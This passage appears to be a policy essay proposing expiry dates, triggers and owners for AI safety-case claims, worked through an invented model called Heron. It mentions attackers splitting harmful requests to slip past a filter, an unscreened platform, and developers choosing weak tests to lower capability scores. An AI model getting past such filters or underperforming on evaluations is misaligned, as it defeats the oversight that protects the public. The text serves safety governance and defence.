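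Companies that build on another company's model may not know when it changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits of such models, found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. In both cases it could check, the provider had not kept to its own stated notice period. The study concludes that an audit result "belongs to a date". Such a company could run a small, fixed set of tests every week to detect changes itself.

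To find the triggers, the owner can write down what would defeat the claim. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of a claim that a small drone has enough charge to complete its mission, which an inaccurate battery monitor would defeat. Similarly, new agent software could defeat the claim that Heron cannot complete an attack on the grid, if it lets Heron handle much longer tasks, so somebody has to watch for such software.

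The last valid day can be set using the margin rule or the cost balance. Srivastava suggests limits of 90 days when the possible harm is serious and the controls or evidence are weak, 180 days when it is serious and the controls have passed their tests, and a year for most lesser risks. These figures aren't based on data or calculation either. A named owner has to start the renewal on time, and somebody else should approve it when the possible harm is severe.

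### Labels for outsiders

Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's safety policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. It would be more useful with a label on each main claim:

- **Current:** the last valid day has not passed and no trigger has occurred.
- **Under review:** a trigger has occurred, and the company has set a deadline for its decision. Until then it may not rely on the claim for a new tool, a wider release or a stronger model.
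- **Expired:** the last valid day or the review deadline has passed, or the evidence has turned out to be wrong.
- **Replaced:** a newer claim has taken over, and the label links to it.

Without a deadline for reviews, a company could keep an awkward claim under review for years. Old entries should stay on the tracker so that anyone can look up what the company claimed on a given day. If a claim turns out to have been wrong for some time, the company should backdate the claim's expiry to the first day it was wrong. Anthropic did something similar when it found the gap in its contractor filters and raised a risk rating it had given in its February report.

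Labels could also help attackers, since a notice that a filter's coverage has expired would encourage them to try getting past it. The company should tell its board and regulator immediately, and publish the label once it has closed the gap or after 14 days, whichever comes first. By then it should already have shut off the affected route.

### What happens when a claim expires

A public notice is the easiest consequence to impose when a document expires. It doesn't change the model, so it reduces harm only if customers, insurers or officials act on it. That may be enough for a claim that would do limited damage if it were wrong, such as an estimate of monthly losses from fraud.

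A better, more cautious default is for the company to treat an expired claim as false until somebody renews it, because the developer bears the burden of proof. If the claim that Heron can't carry out the attack expires, managers have to assume that it can and ask whether the filter alone is enough. If it is, customers notice no difference. Under Srivastava's similar rules, a claim without valid evidence becomes "Unresolved", and the company may not give full permission to operate while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

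If the remaining safeguards are not enough, the company has to restrict access in a way that blocks the route to harm. Srivastava points out that limiting a system to a small share of users reduces only the scale of the problem. If the company offered Heron to 5% of its customers, an attacker among them could still use it. Removing Heron's network access would make the attack much harder for everyone.

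The company could also stop training more capable models. This suits claims about the company as a whole, such as its ability to contain a model during training, but it would not stop somebody misusing Heron today. Companies can at least slow down when they have reason to. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

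The company should decide in advance what happens when a claim expires. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision. An expiry rule worded like that would require the company to do little more than discuss its options. The register should name the consequence and the person who must carry it out. Exceptions need a named approver and, as Srivastava proposes, their own expiry date.

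### A register for Heron

On 1 May, the register for Heron might look like this, with all details invented:

| Claim | Evidence date | Depends most on | What triggers a review | Last valid day | Owner | If it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: Heron has at most a 20% chance of completing a grid attack | 15 March | Model, tools, agent software | New tools or agent software | 30 June | Head of capability testing | Assume that it can |
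| Filter coverage: the filter screens all traffic | 1 May | Settings on each platform | A test message sets off no alarm | 2 May | Filter engineer | Close the unscreened platform |
| Filter strength: the filter stops determined attackers | 10 April | Filter version, agent software | A new jailbreak or new agent software | 10 July | Red-team lead | Remove network access |
| Fraud: losses stay below $200,000 a month | 30 April | Number of users | A month with higher losses | 31 August | Head of fraud prevention | Public notice |
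| Comparison: Heron adds little to existing danger | 20 April | A rival's model and its access rules | Either one changes, or new agent software | 20 July | Policy lead | Judge Heron on absolute risk alone |
| Completeness: the assessment covers every important risk | 1 March | List of platforms and uses | An incident nobody foresaw | 1 September | Chief risk officer | Stop training stronger models |

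The margin rule sets the date for the inability claim. With an accepted chance of 20%, Heron's margin is 2, which lasts 3.6 months at METR's current rate. Using that rate is cautious, because people probably improve an existing model more slowly than companies release better ones. With a three-month lead time, the head of capability testing had to start the renewal around the beginning of April.

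Software renews the coverage claim every day by sending test messages. Under Srivastava's rules, permission to operate may not outlast any evidence it depends on, so a literal reading would end Heron's permission every day. It makes more sense to treat the daily test as a standing condition and to base the permission's expiry date on the claims that people renew, the earliest of which expires on 30 June.

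### Three events

**New agent software.** On 12 May an outside developer publishes software that splits a long task among several copies of a model. Such software can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a test in unfamiliar environments with software that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

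The company cannot hold back somebody else's software until it has tested Heron with it, so the inability claim for the model already on sale goes under review. Filter strength also goes under review, because the software might break a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. The policy lead must also rerun the comparison with the rival, since the software might help one model more than the other.

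By 26 May, testers have found that Heron's time horizon with the new software is 9 hours. On METR's simplest curve, that gives it an 18% chance of completing the 40-hour attack, just under the limit. The company could renew its inability claim, but the remaining margin would last only 17 days at the current pace, and a full review takes three months. On 1 June, after red-teamers confirm that the filter catches the split-up requests, the company replaces the claim with one that relies on the filter.

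On 3 June, a test message on a new platform for business customers fails to set off an alarm. The platform opened on 28 May, but nobody had added it to the list for daily tests. The failure is more serious than it would have been in April, because the filter is now the only barrier. Srivastava's default in that situation is to stop the system.

The company can keep Heron running on its website, where test messages still set off the alarm. It closes the business platform, backdates the expiry there to 28 May, and searches the unscreened conversations. One team corrects the setting and another checks the repair, as Srivastava requires for severe risks. The platform reopens on 5 June. The company puts the completeness claim under review, because other platforms may also be missing from the list.

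On 20 June, a rival releases a stronger model to approved customers and withdraws the older one that anybody could use. The comparison claim expires that day, a month early, because it relied on the older model being available. Heron may now be the most capable model that an anonymous attacker can get.

If the rival had released the stronger model to everyone, Heron would have seemed to add even less danger, even though the public would have been less safe. Attackers could also have used that model to look for ways past Heron's filter. A company should therefore not rely only on a comparison with rivals to justify a release.

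| Claim | 12 May | 3 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Under review | Replaced | Replaced |
| Filter coverage | Current | Expired on one platform | Current |
| Filter strength | Under review | Current | Current |
| Fraud | Current | Current | Current |
| Comparison | Under review | Current | Expired |
| Completeness | Current | Under review | Under review |

If the safety case had carried a single expiry date of 30 June, it would have looked valid throughout all three events.

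### How much of the updating software can do

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and presents reusable patterns for safety arguments. One pattern is for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this by showing that the update followed an approved procedure, that the new version is no less safe than the old one, and that live indicators have stayed within limits set in advance. Lee and colleagues also envisage software that adds new test results to the case, a tool that helps regulators check it, and a registry of approved versions.

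They acknowledge that live systems can produce an overwhelming amount of evidence, that revising an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes is computationally complex, and that the field lacks common standards and robust tools for doing so. Their case study compares an AI and a human reviewer with two human reviewers on 200 synthetic bids for government contracts, and doesn't test the updating pattern.

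The developer should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full review, not just with the one before it. If ten updates each lowered a filter's success rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate would fall from 99% to 96%, and four times as many harmful requests would get through. A test with 1,000 requests would probably miss every one of those drops if it compared each version only with the previous one.

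Software is most useful for simple checks that people would otherwise have to repeat. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends continuous automated auditing mainly for system-level controls, where assurance goes out of date quickly. Heron's daily filter test is an example. Automated auditing interrupts staff less than repeated requests for records, but it requires upfront investment and skills that internal audit teams often lack.

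AI models can help with reviews, but the published evidence does not support leaving the decision to them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, all now well behind the best, on reviewing four assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. One model correctly reported that the case for a medical pump gave no evidence for its claim about preventing overdoses, but another wrongly reported the same fault in a second claim. The models did not consistently flag claims marked as unfinished, and their ratings of the same case mostly agreed no more often than chance would predict.

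Newer models are much more capable, but judgement is still difficult to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error for each model was about 10 points. Choosing between proposals differs from reviewing a safety case, but a program can't check the answer to either. Researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time at first, and 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements.

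For now, a company could let an AI reviewer change a claim's status from current to under review, but require a person to change it back. A false alarm takes up some staff time, while a mistaken renewal could leave a dangerous model on sale.

### Objections

Owners may renew documents without properly checking them. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and an owner whose deadline is tomorrow has a strong reason to sign. The company can require new evidence for every renewal and ask someone who did not write the claim to try to disprove it. It could test these checks by planting realistic errors in documents due for renewal, such as results from the wrong version of a model, and counting how many the human and AI reviewers catch. If they miss most of the errors, a renewal is little evidence that a document is still accurate.

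Reviewers are also scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should probably already be working continuously inside AI companies, much as federal inspectors do in American meat plants. But it says evaluators and developers would both need more capacity, and suggests reviews of flexible length in the meantime. Giving each claim its own date saves only a modest amount of work. At the intervals in Heron's register, people would renew claims about 16 times a year, not counting renewals prompted by triggers, compared with 20 if they renewed all five claims together every three months. The company could save more work by automating simple checks and sharing claims between models that use the same filter.

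When there is still too much work, Srivastava would fund reviews of the most serious risks first, reserve some capacity for random audits, and report the rest to managers as unfunded. If nobody had time to renew a claim, it would expire, and the company would have to act more cautiously or hire more reviewers. If companies published the hours spent on reviews and the number of late renewals, outsiders could see whether the shortage of reviewers was delaying renewals of minor claims or serious ones.

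Developers might avoid tests that could trigger a review, which could defeat a rule based only on triggers. A last valid day would still apply if no one ran a test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Weak tests are harder to prevent than missing ones. A company that wanted a low score for GPT-6 Astra could have chosen the software that gave 62.7%, so outside testers should choose some of the methods. If companies' scores fell further below outsiders' scores for the same models after an expiry rule took effect, that would be good evidence that companies were avoiding reviews.

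Withdrawing a model can harm the people who use it. A security team that relies on Heron to find flaws in its own network would be less safe without it. Most expired claims should not lead to withdrawal, since the company can often switch off one tool or platform and give vetted users a temporary exception. It could also go back to an older model, but only if it has kept that model's register current. Otherwise it may replace one expired claim with several. To measure the disruption to users, companies could announce a rehearsal, switch off a tool for an hour and record what stops working, then weigh that disruption against the harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

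Strict expiry dates may penalise candid companies while their rivals carry on as before. A developer that publishes six precise claims has six that can expire, while one that only calls its models safe has none. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. They also found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to weaken across the industry. A regulator could reduce the penalty for candour by setting a minimum list of claims and treating any missing claim as expired. Until then, a company that adopts expiry dates when its rivals don't will probably be at some disadvantage. This objection would be stronger if early adopters started making fewer or vaguer claims, or if customers moved to rivals that published no dates.

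Putting an expiry date on a vague claim would make it seem more exact than it is. Cotra considers AI companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise for anyone to verify, and she thinks the risk is hard to bound confidently even over months. She would rather see companies and outside investigators publish far more of their evidence.

Nobody can yet name a reliable trigger for expiring a claim that a model has no harmful aims, which is a strong objection to giving it an expiry date. The company should publish its evidence without labeling the claim current, and rely on safeguards that would work even if the claim were false. The objection is much weaker for a claim that a filter screens all traffic, because a test message can check it. For claims in between, a company could give the same evidence to several independent reviewers and ask each for the last day the claim would be valid.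 A date would be useful if their answers differed by a few weeks, but the company should treat the claim as unsupported if some said next week and others next year.
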